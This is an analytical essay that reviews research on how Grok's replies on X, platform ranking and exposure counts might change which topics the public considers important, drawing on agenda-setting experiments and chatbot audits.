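The models also tended to favor similar arguments. All eight emphasized socially libertarian arguments more than the list did, and most leaned left on economic questions, Grok 4 least of all. A shared tendency like this could affect the public agenda more than large but random variation, because the same supporting subjects would recur across answers. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured only the text and leave its effect on readers to later work.

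Selective answering is the easiest of these to overlook because it leaves no text behind. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's test, Google's Gemma 4 refused a question about prostitution at all six lengths, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused one about sex selection at five of the six, while Grok 4 answered every question. On X, however, Grok leaves about 38% of calls unanswered, for reasons that outsiders don't know. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 calls concern immigration, and the bot answers 62,000 calls, only 5,000 of them about immigration. The topic then falls from 10% of all calls to about 8% of answered calls, regardless of what the bot writes in its replies.

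The added topic share misses this shift, since it compares replies only with the prompts that received them. The selection effect needs its own subtraction:

selection effect = share of answered prompts − share of all calls

The sum of the two quantities is the total difference between what users asked about and what the bot wrote about. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues can calculate it from their pairs, because both started from Grok's replies. A new study would also have to collect the unanswered calls.

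### What the first large sample of Grok exchanges shows

Bobek and colleagues come closest to measuring added topics. Their model labelled prompts and replies separately on nine subjects, but they publish only the combined figures. Politics came up in 38.0% of prompt-reply pairs, entertainment in 35.5%, science in 21.8%, economy in 21.6%, society in 15.6%, crime in 11.9%, war in 9.5% and health in 8.7%. These figures total more than 100% because a post could have several labels. They cover all the topics in conversations with Grok, and users may have chosen nearly all of them. Users called Grok inside an existing thread in 79.8% of cases, a median of 5.18 hours after the thread began.

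With the separate labels, the subtraction would take a few minutes, but the result would be hard to trust. To check the labels, two research assistants read 500 exchanges, and their agreement on topics was only 0.558 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed more on the purpose of the prompt, at 0.673. If two people who read the same thread often disagree about its topic, we have no firm standard for correcting the model.

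The model's accuracy on topics, averaged over sensitivity and specificity, was 0.762, so sensitivity + specificity − 1 is about 0.52. Even if the error rates were the same for prompts and replies, a true excess of 2 points would be measured as about 1. The rates may well differ, and the correction requires separate rates for prompts and replies. The check doesn't provide these because the assistants labelled the topic of the entire thread.

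The categories are also too broad for the question. Bobek and colleagues told the model to apply a label only if the topic was "a substantial focus of the post". One sentence about immigration in an answer about rents would not qualify, although that is the most likely way for a bot to bring up a subject nobody asked about. Narrower questions would probably help with both problems. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had annotators decide whether an answer raised one specific argument, agreement between annotators was 0.85. Asking whether a post mentions immigration is closer to that task than sorting a thread into politics, society or economy.

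The mix of topics also depends on who calls the bot. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users called Grok only once, and entertainment came up more often in their exchanges than in those of repeat users (37.8% against 32.6%). Only 11% of one-time users and 13% of repeat users had verified accounts, a status that now usually comes with a paid subscription. After X put in-thread requests behind its paywall in March 2026, the people who could still call Grok were a small and probably unusual part of the 2025 users, so the 2025 topic shares may not describe them.

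Bobek and colleagues also tested whether Grok's presence under a post was associated with other attention to it. Of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, 11.2% received at least one request for a Community Note. After adjustment for likes, replies, followers, subject and other features, the number of Grok prompts on a post was not significantly associated with these requests (p = 0.098) or with notes that raters found helpful. The estimate for requests is fairly precise and is compatible with anything from almost no change to about 7% higher odds of a request for a typical difference in the number of prompts.

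This is not evidence that Grok draws no attention to topics. People request a note when they doubt a single post, so someone who has just begun to think about immigration has no reason to request one. If Grok's answers led people to reply, adjusting for replies could also remove part of any real effect. The headline finding also leaves out a small, significant link in the supplementary analyses between the number of prompts on a post and the chance that volunteers write a note about it.

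Over time, Grok may have drawn attention away from Community Notes. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared Community Notes activity after Grok's launch with a projection from the three months before it, and found fewer requests, contributors, notes and ratings than projected. This is compatible with Bobek and colleagues' result, because activity could fall overall without falling more on the posts with the most Grok prompts.

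### Fact-check requests and the belief experiment

The largest dataset is in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

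People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. A bot that only checks claims will therefore write a lot about the topics Republican accounts post about, even if its added topic share is zero.

Both bots rated some of the same posts, and their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time and directly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. Those posts would also be useful for measuring added topics. Because both bots were responding to the same post, differences in the topics they raised would have to come from the bots or from how users phrased their requests. Researchers could reduce the influence of phrasing by keeping only bare requests such as "is this true?".

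On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's programming interface did better than the public account. Studies like Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's test a model through such an interface, but the public account works from different instructions and a live thread, so it may choose different topics and reach different verdicts.

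Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Seeing an AI fact-check made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the text, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. By contrast, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that a chatbot's perceived politics made no difference to how well it reduced trust in false headlines. Perhaps people react more to Grok's reputation, or its owner's, than to a political label.

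This experiment measured a content effect, because its outcome was belief. It shows that people take in the content of these replies, which is a precondition for a topic effect, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect. The next experiment of this kind could easily add a question about how important participants think each topic is.

### Why the shares of fact-checking disagree

The share of fact-checks matters here because the bot has little opportunity to add topics when it is checking a fact. Renault and colleagues put the share at 7.6%, Bobek and colleagues at 17.8%, and Mei and colleagues at 21.7%.

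The two higher figures differ mostly because the studies counted purposes differently. Bobek and colleagues gave each prompt exactly one purpose, while Mei and colleagues allowed several. In Mei and colleagues' data, 16% of the information-seeking exchanges, or about 8% of the whole sample, were also fact-checks. If each of these had been assigned only one category, the share of fact-checks would have been between 13.5% and 21.7%, a range that includes 17.8%. Labelling errors could also explain some of the difference, since Mei and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes mislabelled arguments with Grok as fact-checks.

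That doesn't explain the 7.6% figure. Renault and colleagues give it as a share of all interactions, while the other two teams sampled only exchanges that Grok had answered. But with a reply rate of 62%, fact-check requests would make up only about 12% of answered exchanges even if Grok had answered every one. The remaining gap probably comes from Renault and colleagues' stricter definition of a fact-check request. *Indicator*'s article on an earlier version of their paper describes requests to check other people's posts, 447,083 of which used the most common wording, "is this true". Bobek and colleagues counted any prompt that asks whether a claim is true or asks for evidence for it, which includes many questions about claims from outside X.

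The broader definition of a fact-check is more useful for estimating added topics, because a narrow question limits the answer in much the same way wherever the claim came from. Even by the highest figure, though, more than three-quarters of exchanges are not fact-checks.

### Audits of which issues chatbots raise

Researchers can write their own questions, rather than wait for users' prompts, and record which issues a chatbot mentions. They don't need to label these questions because they already know what each one contains. However, people on X may never ask those questions.

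*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 audit of systems that newer models have long since replaced. In the week before the European Parliament and US presidential elections, the researchers used automated browsers in five European countries and 15 US counties to query four search engines. They also put similar questions to Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT, and collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers.

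For the United States, they asked about the most important election issues and sorted the issues by which party's voters cared more about them. On Google, 83% of mentions were of issues that mattered more to Republicans. Leaving out the economy lowered the figure to 62%, so that one broad category accounted for much of the imbalance. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance in voter surveys, though the US part of the audit had only 77 chatbot answers.

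The European results depended on the benchmark. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than its standing in the polls would suggest, but not more than news coverage did. Google exceeded both benchmarks, the polls by 30 points and the news by 17. An added topic share avoids the choice between polls and news by using the prompts as its benchmark. The drawback is that a bot that repeated the news in every thread would score high, while an audit against news coverage would find nothing unusual about it. Chatbots also refused some of the European questions, far more often in some countries than in others, so selective answering can vary by place as well as by topic.

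Geiß found that in the 2025 Norwegian campaign, chatbots mostly emphasized the same issues as the news unless the query included personal details. They differed more on parties, giving all the major ones roughly equal attention while the news concentrated on the largest. Personal details also changed which parties the chatbots emphasized. Geiß also surveyed a small number of voters and concluded that chatbots still had little influence, because few people used them for politics and most of those who did asked ordinary questions.

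That conclusion may not carry over to Grok. The voters in Geiß's survey had to open a chatbot and type something about themselves, while bystanders on X see an answer that someone else requested. Grok's tools can also analyse a user's profile, so personal details could influence an answer even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Researchers could test this by having accounts with different posting histories ask the same question under the same post and comparing the topics of the replies.

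## Counting who sees the replies and what the platform's ranking adds

A topic that a bot adds to a reply can affect only the people who see the reply. This audience is measured in exposures. An exposure is one display of a reply to one user, which X reports as a view. One reply may get five views and another five million, so the number of replies that mention a topic is a poor measure of how much attention the topic gains.

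### The typical reply and the average reply

The most useful figures come from Mei and colleagues' three-month sample from 2025. The 35,375 replies still available after 48 hours averaged 147 views, but the median was only 20. About 75% had no likes, 57% had no responses and 95% had no reposts.

The root posts in the same sample had a median of 39,304 views. Mei and colleagues offer three reasons for the gap. People who call Grok have far fewer followers than people who write root posts, and half of them have 184 or fewer. They also post slightly more often at quiet hours in the United States. Most importantly, they call Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when the root post has probably already received most of its views. The sampling also makes the gap look larger than it is for an ordinary thread. Because the team started from Grok's replies, a root post with a thousand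 Grok replies was a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one, and posts with many Grok replies tend to be viral.

For total exposure, the average matters more than the median because total views equal the number of replies times the average, however uneven the distribution. Half the replies had at most 20 views each, so that half contributed at most 10 of the average 147 views per reply, or 7%. The other half got at least 93% of all views and averaged at least 274 views each. The median is the right figure for someone who wants to know whether anyone will notice the answer to their own question.

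The average is also the less certain of the two. Grok wrote about 19 million English replies over those three months, and the team retrieved roughly one in 550. If the sample contained a single reply with a million views, that reply would account for 28 of the average's 147 views. The sample probably missed the most-viewed replies, but ten missing replies with 10 million views each would raise the true average by only about 5 views.

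### Thirty million views a day

Grok posted an average of 8,499 English replies an hour during the study, which gives a simple estimate of daily exposure:

8,499 replies × 24 hours × 147 views ≈ 30 million views a day

Other assumptions give different totals.

| Assumption | Views per day |
|---|---|
| English replies, average of 147 views | 30 million |
| Median of 20 views in place of the average | 4 million |
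| Replies missing after 48 hours had no views | 25 million |
| All languages, if other replies also average 147 views | 46 million |
| English replies, if only verified users could ask | 6 million |

The second row shows a mistake that is easy to make after reading that the typical reply has 20 views. The last row is a rough guess at the effect of the March 2026 paywall. It is based on the assumption that askers with verified accounts, about 20% of those in Mei and colleagues' sample, would have kept asking at the same rate and for the same audience.

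Similarweb estimates that the platform has 125 million daily mobile users, so 30 million views a day is about one view for every four users. Nobody knows how the views are distributed. Thirty million people might each see one reply, or three million who spend hours in political threads might each see ten.

The sum leaves out several ways people see Grok's answers. When users post a screenshot of an answer, or copy text from an old one into a new argument, the views count toward their own post. The omission of screenshots could be large, because people take them of answers they expect others to find funny or outrageous. X's private explain button leaves no public reply to count, but its answers can also introduce new topics. The sum also omits views after the first 48 hours, which are probably few for most replies. The Grok account also publishes its own posts, including a marketing video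 from 27 August 2025 that drew more than 78 million views, as many as all the account's English replies get in two and a half days.

The sum overcounts readers. It counts each time a reply is displayed, so someone who returns to a thread three times can add three views. It also includes the asker's own views. If every asker looks at the answer twice, those views are a tenth of the total for a median reply but only about 1% of the total across all replies. A larger problem is that a display doesn't mean anyone read the text. People scroll quickly through long threads, and an added topic often appears in the second or third sentence of an answer.

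### Fewer likes and fewer responses

Grok's views are hard to compare with human users' because Mei and colleagues give no view figure for ordinary replies in the same threads. *@GrokSet* does compare likes and responses. Excluding root posts, human posts in its threads averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 responses, while Grok's averaged 38.8 and 2.55. Because some threads are much more popular than others, the researchers also fitted a model that compares posts within the same thread, and found that Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer responses. People quoted Grok slightly more often than they quoted one another, at 0.68 quotes per post against 0.55.

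The researchers suggest that Grok lacks the identity and emotional intensity that make people respond to one another. A simpler explanation is that an answer often settles a question and leaves little to add. Neither explanation implies that fewer people read the answers. The gap in likes is small, and someone can notice a topic in a post without liking or replying to it.

Grok's posts in *@GrokSet* averaged 38.8 likes, about 50 times the average of 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. Replies in that sample had one like for every 188 views. At that rate, 38.8 likes would correspond to about 7,300 views, though the rate may well be different in busy threads. *@GrokSet* evidently contains many more popular threads than a random sample would, so its averages can't replace the 147 views per reply in the daily sum. But they show that Grok's answers can each reach thousands of people when the thread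 is popular.

### Figures from 2026

Newer figures are for requests and replies, not views. Mantzarlis wrote on 11 March 2026, the day before the paywall, that tens of thousands of users a day were asking Grok for fact-checks. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected just over two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study of sexualised images of real people. Their collection method limited that total, because ten accounts visited Grok's replies page at random times, received about twenty recent conversations per visit and stayed under a limit of 3,000 requests a day. The resulting figure of some 55,000 conversations a day is therefore only a minimum for Grok's traffic.

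Their data should show how much Grok's traffic fell after the paywall. The time between the first and last of twenty consecutive conversations shows how often Grok was replying at that moment, and the collection ran from three weeks before the paywall to two weeks after it. Until someone does this calculation and measures views again, 30 million views a day is an estimate for autumn 2025, and the figure for late 2026 could be several times lower.

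### How ranking changes the audience

X normally ranks the replies under a post by their predicted relevance to the reader rather than by time, and readers have to scroll to reach the lower-ranked ones. A Grok answer appears below the prompt post, so most people see it only if the prompt post ranks high. A prompt post from someone with 184 followers, written seven hours into a thread with thousands of replies, usually doesn't rank high.

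The paywall may have raised the average number of views per answer since 2025. X advertises better placement of replies as a benefit of its paid plans, and only users with such a plan can now call Grok in a thread. If average views have risen, the table's 6 million is too low.

Ranking also affects the main feed. In the code that X published in 2023, a model predicted how likely a user was to like, repost or reply to each post. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added the results, and put the posts with the highest totals at the top. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like. X has changed the system since then, so these numbers are out of date, but they illustrate why a busy thread can spread. Every Grok exchange adds two posts to a thread, the user's and the bot's. If this activity raises the predicted probability that the next reader will join in, the feed shows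 the root post to more people. *Disinformation Spillover* (2024) examines a dishonest version of this process, in which operators use bots to fake engagement. Those accounts hide that they are bots, whereas Grok is visibly labelled and posts at a user's request, but a model that only registers activity may treat both alike.

Even a small lift would matter, because a 0.4% increase for a root post with 39,304 views adds about as many displays as the average Grok answer gets in total. But those extra displays are of the root post, whose topic a user chose. A topic the bot added gains only from new readers who open the thread and scroll down to the answer. The lift would also occur if Grok had replied with an irrelevant joke, so it is an effect of having the bot but not a topic effect.

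Posts in X's ranked feed tend to have more comments than posts in its time-ordered feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first hundred posts that participants saw in each feed. The ranked posts had a mean of 722 comments and a median of 56, compared with a mean of 145 and a median of 3 for the time-ordered posts. This doesn't show that comments raise a post's rank, because an interesting post would attract both comments and a high rank. Testing whether comments raise rank requires cases in which whether a bot replies is close to random.

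### Two field studies on Weibo

In January 2024, Weibo was running an account called CommentRobot. Users tagged it in their own posts to request a comment, much as X users tag Grok, and it commented on about 40% of those posts. In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (2025), Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov compared posts that got a comment from the bot with posts that didn't. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), the data covered more than 106,000 posts by 64,000 users. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

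The users' posts averaged roughly three or four comments in the two months before the study, so a 23% increase is at most about one more comment per post. But the new comments were often part of conversations between people rather than answers to the bot, as we would expect if the whole thread had received a lift.

The bot might have picked posts that were going to do well anyway. However, the team found nearly the same increase when it kept only the treated posts on which the bot had commented first, which makes it unlikely that the bot was just replying to posts already drawing comments. The team also ran a randomised online experiment with 348 Weibo users, and the result pointed the same way. A third check used minutes when many people called the bot at once, because each person then had a lower chance of an answer for reasons unrelated to the post. The estimated effect on comments was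 again positive, but it was implausibly large. It was about thirteen times the main estimate on the study's logarithmic scale, which would mean about seventeen times as many comments. Either the variation in who got an answer was not entirely due to chance, or the estimate reflects very unusual posts, so the 23% is best read as showing only the effect's direction and rough size.

Users who received a comment from CommentRobot mainly went on to write more posts involving the bot, but the comments did not get people to post more overall. The bot itself was therefore the topic that most clearly gained. Grok may have a similar effect, since 6.9% of exchanges in Mei and colleagues' sample were questions about Grok or AI.

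The second study, *When Influencers Delegate Replies* (2026), examines agents that reply in influencers' names. Zhang, Gao and two colleagues identified 225 influencers who had turned the feature on in July and August 2024, and compared people who received an AI reply to a comment with people who commented on the same posts and received none. The average user commented on 0.29 posts a day over the periods before and after combined, and an AI reply raised this by about 0.11. The increase lasted around two weeks. For 91 influencers who adopted the agent in early 2025, the increase was only about 0.02 posts a day, perhaps because the novelty had worn off or because their followers commented less to begin with.

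Levitt (2026) reports in *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* that the agents answered about 5% of comments and that the effect was weaker under posts with many AI replies. Gao told Levitt that an influencer whose agent answers everyone would seem "too desperate". Replies also worked better when they were relevant to the comment and arrived neither instantly nor too late. In one example, a follower of an influencer who was obsessed with a carrot juice wrote that they liked the tomato flavour, and the agent stayed on the same subject, praising the tomato flavour and suggesting they try another.

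This second study is weaker evidence about Grok than the first because its participants had received replies themselves, while most of Grok's audience are bystanders. The agent also replies on behalf of an influencer the follower likes, whereas Grok doesn't represent anyone in the thread. The AI replies had no significant effect under posts where the influencer had personally replied before the agent did.

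Other experiments suggest that AI text can reduce engagement with a thread. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two preregistered experiments in simulated social media, in which people who saw AI summaries of a discussion wrote better comments but engaged less with the threads. Given this result and the 37.5% gap in responses in *@GrokSet*, it is unclear whether a Grok answer increases or reduces engagement with a thread on X. The difference may come from the task, since CommentRobot made friendly remarks that invited a response, whereas a summary or fact-check gives readers a reason to stop.

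In the summary experiments, participants' comments also became more similar in meaning to the AI summaries they had seen. If Grok's answers have the same influence, people who join a thread may take up the subjects the bot mentioned, even if the thread has fewer comments overall. The influence on X is probably weaker, because a summary at the top of a discussion is much harder to overlook than an answer far down in it.

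### Randomised experiments on the feed

The best evidence that ranking can change people's priorities comes from experiments on feeds. They did not test reply bots.

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the time-ordered one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, some of them at Twitter, later used this group to measure amplification, the extra exposure a post gets from ranking compared with a time-ordered feed. The Conversation reports that they compared about 46.5 million users of the ranked feed with 11.6 million in the control group. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified mainstream-right politicians more than mainstream-left ones. The study, published in 2022, measured what reached users' screens and did not ask which issues they cared about. Twitter's owner and the feed's software have changed since.

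In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active X users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned participants to either the ranked or the time-ordered feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. One task was to rank policy areas by priority. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it favoured issues that matter more to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

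Among people who had previously used the time-ordered feed, those who switched to the ranked one scored 0.425 on average and those who stayed scored 0.378, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Among people already on the ranked feed, switching it off made no significant difference. Party identification and hostility toward the other party didn't change in either group.

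The priorities question makes this experiment unusually relevant to agenda-setting, because a ranking of issues is close to what researchers mean by salience. But the score combines several issues and measures only whether a person's list became more Republican. Someone could move immigration up the list after seeing more posts about it, or after coming to agree with conservatives more generally. The second explanation has some support, because the same participants also became more critical of the investigations into Donald Trump and of Ukraine's president.

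The team attributes the lopsided result to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was turned off. People who had chosen the time-ordered feed may also differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't capture. Similarly, an experiment that only turns a reply bot off could show no change in people's priorities even if turning the bot on had shifted them.

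The 4.7 points can't be applied to Grok. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, after the experiment had ended, so no participant saw a Grok reply. The experiment also changed much more of what people saw than Grok's replies would. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the time-ordered feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, so ranking replaced at least 15 of every hundred posts. If Grok's replies get 30 million views a day, a person who scrolls past a hundred posts a day would see one every four days, or about a quarter of a post per hundred. Ranking therefore changed some sixty times as much material, before considering what the material was about.

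A reply bot could partly offset the fall in news posts in people's feeds. Mantzarlis observes that Grok's fact-checks still rely on mainstream sources such as Reuters and Wikipedia. If an answer also takes its supporting subjects from these sources, it may bring some of the news agenda back to people who see little news in their feeds.

### Reaching campaigns and journalists

A reply that few people see can still matter if those people decide what many others see. The nearest evidence is about campaigns, from *Social bots as agenda-builders*, a study of the 2022 Ohio elections by Phillip Arceneaux and colleagues. They followed 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public and 2,064 accounts that a program had classified as probable bots. As with tone, they tested whether one group's attention to each of 17 issues predicted another's.

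The suspected bots' attention predicted the campaigns' attention on four issues, the press's on one and the public's on one. With 17 issues and three other groups, there are 51 possible links, and two or three would appear by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so six is only slightly more than expected. The public's attention predicted the bots' attention on eight issues, so the bots seem to have followed the public more than they led it. The University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment* opens by saying that bots "significantly shaped" the election agenda, but it also quotes the researchers' judgement that "their impact was moderate".

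Reply bots would probably follow the public even more closely, since users start most of their exchanges. Campaigns may also have less reason to react to them. A campaign may mistake hundreds of accounts pushing an issue for voters, but it is unlikely to make that mistake with a labelled bot.

Journalists have a more direct connection to Grok through Mantzarlis's tracker at *Indicator*, which they can use to find stories. For each day, the tracker identifies the post that drew the most Grok fact-checks within 24 hours of publication. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok's verdict on breaking news, and lists cases in which it spread falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. But he argues that the requests are still informative, because a post that makes many people ask Grok whether it is true may well contain "viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim".

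The users' requests draw the reporter's attention whether Grok calls the claim true or false. Grok gives people a standard phrase and a single account to address, so a program can count doubts that would otherwise be scattered. Without Grok, reporters could still look at views or Community Notes, so some of these stories would appear anyway. Grok's errors can also become news, and then the topic that gains attention is again Grok itself.

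No one has measured how many stories begin this way, but the tracker could be used to find out. On many days the top post will have only a few more requests than the runner-up. If the subjects of these top posts got more news coverage in the following week than those of the close runners-up, the listing would probably be the reason.

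## How much attention to a topic changes its perceived importance

To estimate the topic effect from views, a researcher needs the effect per exposure, which is the average change in a topic's perceived importance when one person reads one mention of it. Agenda-setting research doesn't provide this number directly, because much of it reports correlations and its experiments gave people far more of a topic than one sentence in a reply. A reasonable working figure for a plain mention is about a tenth of a point on a 100-point importance scale, but this rests on a long extrapolation and could easily be ten times too high or too low.

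### Why correlations can't supply the number

Since McCombs and Shaw's study in Chapel Hill, many researchers have correlated the coverage that topics get with public concern about them. Luo and colleagues (2019) averaged such correlations from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. The average correlation can't be used as the effect of coverage, because it measures how closely coverage and concern move together, not how much concern changes when coverage does.

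The correlation between news coverage and public concern doesn't show how much more concern goes with each extra story. In two invented towns, the newspaper runs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 stories on five topics. In Northtown, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of residents call these topics the most important problem, so each extra story goes with half a percentage point more concern. In Southtown, the shares are 14.8%, 14.9%, 15.0%, 15.1% and 15.2%, so each extra story goes with a hundredth of a point more. The correlation is 1 in both towns, although concern rises fifty times as steeply in Northtown. Averaging the correlations from more towns would not reveal how steeply concern rises.

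Correlations also don't show the direction of influence. *Who Leads? Who Follows?* compared the issues that the media, members of Congress and ordinary Americans gave attention to on social media. The media's attention correlated with every other group's, from 0.52 for Democrats in Congress to 0.79 for supporters of either party, but the paper notes that these figures don't show who influenced whom. Taking time into account doesn't always resolve this. *Whose morning, whose evening?* tested how well the issue agendas of X and online news in Türkiye predicted each other during a 31-day election campaign. All 122 coefficients were between 0.874 and 0.971, which we would expect if X users and journalists were both following the same campaign.

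Strong correlations between groups can also hide weak ones at the individual level. *Who Is Affecting Who* compared the topics that 72,344 Twitter users posted about with the agenda of the public as a whole. The average correlation was only 0.27, and about 60% of users had no significant positive correlation. An effect per exposure has to describe individuals because each exposure is one person seeing a reply.

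Researchers could instead ask people what news they have seen and which issues concern them, then compare the answers. But Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, warns that biases in how people report their own media use can create artificial correlations with their opinions. For instance, someone who worries about crime may be more likely to remember a crime story. Bartels considered laboratory experiments the most convincing evidence of media effects at the time, though he had doubts about how well their results apply to ordinary life.

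### Newscasts with added stories

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch the evening news at Yale on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were seeing the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had inserted older stories about a chosen problem into the middle, usually cutting an unrelated story to make room.

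Participants answered questions about eight national problems before the first broadcast and again a day after the last one. For each problem, they said how important it was, whether the government should do more about it, how much they cared and how often they talked about it. The four answers added up to a score from 4 to 20. The table shows the difference in scores, converted to a 100-point scale, between people who saw the extra stories and people who didn't, after adjusting for their earlier answers.

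| Problem | Viewers of the extra stories | Extra stories | Total length | Difference in importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, November 1980 | 13 | 4 | 18 minutes | 10.6 points |
| Defence, February 1981 | 15 | 5 | 17 minutes | 7.2 points |
| Pollution, February 1981 | 14 | 5 | 15 minutes | 12.5 points |
| Inflation, February 1981 | 15 | 8 | 21 minutes | 1.2 points |

The effects on defence and pollution were large enough to reorder people's priorities. In the 1980 experiment, defence rose from sixth to second place among the eight problems. Inflation's score hardly changed despite getting the most airtime, probably because it already averaged 18.5 out of 20 at the start. A bot should likewise have little effect on the perceived importance of a topic that already tops people's concerns.

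The stories were not neutral, which is their main weakness for estimating a topic effect. Viewers heard that American weapons production had declined and that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces. The differences in the table are therefore between a slanted mention and no mention, and some of each difference comes from the alarming content.

The groups were also small, with 13 and 15 people, so a difference had to reach about 0.65 standard deviations, which is large, to be statistically significant. Significant estimates from small experiments tend to be too large. Iyengar and colleagues also assigned newscasts to whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, not to individuals, so the 1980 experiment can have had only a few sessions. Participants sometimes chatted while they watched, so one outspoken viewer could have shifted a whole group's answers.

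### Articles published on random dates

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports field experiments with 48 mostly small media outlets that agreed to randomize when some of their articles appeared. For each experiment, two to five outlets wrote about the same subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as jobs or immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on that subject, then flipped a coin to decide in which week the outlets would publish. In the other week, the outlets tried to publish no more than usual about it. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks, and repeated the procedure 35 times.

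The researchers compared weeks rather than people because an article can influence anyone in the country, including people who never read it, so no group of Americans could serve as an unaffected control. In a 2019 talk about the study, King also explained that observing coverage would not be enough, because outlets compete for readers and so write about subjects readers already care about. He warned that studies without randomisation can suffer from "profound biases", with errors of more than 600%.

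Publishing the articles increased discussion of the policy area by 13,166 posts over the week, or about 62.7% of one day's volume. The *Harvard Gazette* reported that discussion "rose by more than 62 percent", but the extra posts were spread over the six days the team measured, so the average daily increase was about 10%. The increase was larger at first, at 19.4% on the first day after publication, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2017). Page views of the articles also fell quickly, by 95.7% from the first day to the sixth.

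The estimate is also less precise than its three digits suggest. To save money, King and colleagues added experiments only until the result became statistically significant. They note that a rough confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to about twice the estimate, although most of the probability lies close to the estimate. Stopping at significance also makes an overestimate more likely than an underestimate.

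This is strong evidence that attention from a few small sources can change what a country talks about, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect per exposure. The outcome was the number of posts, and people can post about immigration without thinking it has become more important. The *Harvard Gazette* also reports that the articles shifted the balance of opinion by several percentage points, so the effect of drawing attention to a topic is mixed with the effect of what the articles said about it.

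Dividing the extra posts by the number of readers would not help much either. If a week's articles had drawn 100,000 views, there would have been one extra post for every eight views. That rate is hard to believe unless some readers' posts prompted other people to post, in which case much of the increase would come from people who never saw the articles. Grok's replies are less likely to spread this way, since 95% of those in Mei and colleagues' sample had no reposts.

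### True and false stories on the same topic

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) sounds like a correction of the 2017 result. King and three colleagues ran the experiment with Focus Online, a large German news site. They invited visitors to browse what looked like the site's usual front page, and showed each a true or a false version of one short story. Some visitors saw it as news, and others as sponsored content from an outlet the researchers had invented. As soon as a visitor scrolled or clicked, the page closed and three questions appeared.

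The story about crime had a large effect on what people believed. Crime had in fact fallen, and 68.5% of those who read this in the news section said so afterwards, compared with 35.2% of those who read there that it had risen. That is a difference of 33.3 percentage points. When the same texts appeared as sponsored content, the difference was 23.7 points. Results were similar for unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. On all four topics, the stories had almost no effect on attitudes or policy preferences.

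The German experiment doesn't change the 2017 estimate, because everyone in it saw a story about the topic. Any effect of mentioning crime was the same in both groups and cancels out of the comparison. The experiment also didn't measure how important participants thought crime was. The "limited influence" in the title refers to the lack of any effect on attitudes and the small advantage of edited news over paid content.

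The experiment is still relevant to reply bots because a glance at a few sentences changed what people believed, even when the text was labelled as advertising and came from a source they had never heard of. The label marking Grok's account as automated is therefore unlikely to stop readers from taking in a reply.

The near-zero effects on attitudes need more careful interpretation. For crime, the attitude question was how safe people felt walking alone after dark, which is fairly close to concern about crime. But each version of the story had only about 800 readers, so by a rough calculation the experiment could have missed a difference of up to 5 percentage points. One sentence in a Grok reply would surely have a much smaller effect than that.

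### Topics people come across by chance

Most people who see a Grok reply were not looking for it, which researchers call incidental exposure. *Agenda Setting through Social Media* (Feezell, 2018) tested the effect of incidental exposure in an experiment that followed participants over time and gave some of them political information through Facebook. Those participants came to see the issues covered as more important than people who got no political information did. The effect was strongest among people with little interest in politics.

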